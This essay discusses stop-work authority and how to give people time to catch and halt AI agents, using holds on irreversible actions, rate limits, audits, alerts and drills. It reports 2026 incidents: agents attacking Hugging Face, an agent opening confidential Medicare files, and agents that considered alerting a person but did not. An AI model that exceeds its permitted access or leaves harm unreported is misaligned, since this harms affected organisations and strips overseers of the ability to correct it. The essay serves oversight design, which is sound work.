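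An office needs both to keep the disruption from a stop small and to protect workers from punishment for stopping the system. When a stop causes little disruption, it makes sense to act on weak suspicions, most of which are wrong. If a manager criticises an examiner for every mistaken stop, she will wait until she is nearly certain, and the office will lose most of the benefit of making stops less disruptive.

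A quick response further reduces the disruption, because someone who can recognise a false alarm can soon restart the system. In the claims office, an hour's hold would delay 108 correct refusals along with 12 wrong ones. If a specialist arrived and ended the hold after ten minutes, it would delay only 18 correct refusals.

Some employers reward people for stopping work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* quotes a manager whose company averages about 30 stops a year and gives employees tokens and public recognition for good stops. Rewards could encourage frivolous stops, but where most people stay silent, that seems a smaller risk than missing necessary ones.

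### When an AI agent acts faster than people can watch

A worker on Toyota's line can see a defect while the car is still at the station. An AI agent can take many actions before anyone reviews the first one, and their effects may appear in a system that the agent's overseer never looks at.

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to notice what an automated system has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified them as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In the other, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agent opened the files.

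An agent that makes 20 changes an hour, day and night, would make 4,320 changes in the nine days from 11 to 20 July. Almost all of the delay in the response-time formula can come from noticing the problem. Authority to stop a system is useless until somebody knows which system to stop, as is the stop function that the AI Act will require in high-risk systems.

The agents themselves are not a reliable source of warnings. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that at most six of the agents in the Hugging Face incident considered alerting a person, and none did. In October, KJZZ reported that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations. Such reviews can find harm that everyone missed, but only after it has happened.

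### Ways to give people time

Employers can slow or limit an agent so that people have a chance to notice a fault and act on it. In the examples below, the agent makes 20 changes an hour, or 480 a day, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one.

#### Holding irreversible actions

The agent can prepare an irreversible action, such as deleting records or sending a payment, and separate software can block the action until a person approves it. If one change in ten is irreversible, the engineer checks two each hour, which takes 20 minutes in total.

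Holding changes for review delays them, particularly at night. If nobody is on duty for 16 hours, 32 changes will be waiting in the morning, and the engineer will need more than five hours to clear them. The engineer may then start approving them without reading, as people often do when they face a stream of requests from agents.

A hold also misses any action that somebody has wrongly classed as reversible. Opening a confidential file doesn't change it, so a rule that covered only deletions and payments would let the agent open one. But once the agent has passed the information on, nobody can make it private again. Access to sensitive data therefore belongs on the list of irreversible actions, even though the engineer will have more requests to check.

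#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given period. If the limit is 40 changes an hour, a fault that would delete a thousand records in a minute stops after 40. The limit works even if nobody has noticed the fault, so it is useful against kinds of error that no one has foreseen.

An hourly limit on changes also slows useful work. At 40 an hour, an urgent security fix to 500 computers would take 12 and a half hours, so engineers will want a way to lift the limit, and somebody has to control who may do that. Nor does a limit prevent a single disastrous action or harm that builds up slowly. If it applies to each agent separately, a thousand agents could make 40,000 changes an hour without any of them exceeding it, so employers need a cap on the total too.

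#### Reversible changes

An employer can make more actions reversible by keeping old versions of files, keeping deleted records for 30 days, or waiting a day before posting refusal letters. People then have longer to find an error before it does lasting harm. These measures take storage and engineering work, and staff have to practise restoring old versions, or they may find out during an emergency that they can't. Keeping deleted personal data can also conflict with a duty to erase it.

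Undoing an old change gets harder as newer ones build on it. If the engineer finds a mistake after nine days, up to 4,320 later changes may depend on it. Undoing them all could cause more disruption than the mistake did. Undoing a change also can't recover a payment that somebody has already spent, or compensate a claimant for a day without treatment.

#### Sampled audits

An engineer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of changes is wrong and she checks *n* of them, her chance of finding at least one error is approximately:

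1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a reviewer checks 24 changes a day, which takes four hours, and 2% of changes are wrong. Her chance of finding at least one error is about 38% on the first day and about 97% over seven days. These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads, which is optimistic.

A sample usually catches frequent errors but can easily miss rare ones. If one of the agent's 480 changes in a day is dangerous, a sample of 24 has a 5% chance of including it. She can improve her chances by checking all the riskiest changes and sampling the rest, as long as she can tell in advance which are risky. The audit also shows whether the remaining checks work, for example whether engineers have been approving held actions they should have refused.

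#### Automatic alerts

A separate program can watch the agent continuously and alert a person. Of these measures, this is the most likely to cut the time it takes to notice a problem from days to minutes. The employer has to pay someone to be available at all hours and give that person the authority to stop the agent without first contacting a manager.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the program wrongly flags 1% of ordinary changes, one agent causes about five false alarms a day, which an engineer can handle. A thousand agents would cause 4,800 a day, or one every 18 seconds. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the program miss more real faults. The program can also miss kinds of faults its designers didn't think of, and it can't detect actions that never reach its logs.

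An alert system needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. On Toyota's line, production stops at a fixed position unless somebody solves the problem in time. Similarly, an agent could continue with harmless steps after an alert but stop before the next irreversible one unless a person cleared it to go on. An unanswered alert would then delay some work, but the agent would not take an irreversible step just because the engineer was asleep. The stopping point also needs to be chosen carefully, because cutting off an agent halfway through a transfer could remove money from one account before it reaches the other.

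### Stop authority at frontier developers

Frontier developers have sometimes paused their own systems, as OpenAI did with its model for long-running tasks, but those were company decisions. Authority to stop a system would let one engineer on a night shift halt an agent immediately, even if the managers responsible for the release would rather wait.

Google DeepMind staff have asked for the right to refuse projects, but that right would not let them stop a system at once. To give staff the authority to do so, a developer would have to state who may halt which systems, how they can do it at night, and who decides whether to restart them. The person who ordered the stop should have a say in that decision, because otherwise a manager could just switch the system back on.

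The developer would also have to convince staff that stopping a system by mistake won't harm them. This may be difficult at OpenAI after the disputed dismissal of three safety researchers. An engineer who believes the researchers' account will be slower to halt a valuable training run.

Companies could publish how often staff use their authority to stop a system, how long each stop lasted, and how many stops turned out to be unnecessary. A company that reports no stops in a year may have had no problems, or its staff may be afraid to act. Unannounced drills would help show which is true. The company could plant a harmless fault in an agent's work, then record how long it takes someone to notice and halt the agent, and whether that person asks a manager for permission first.
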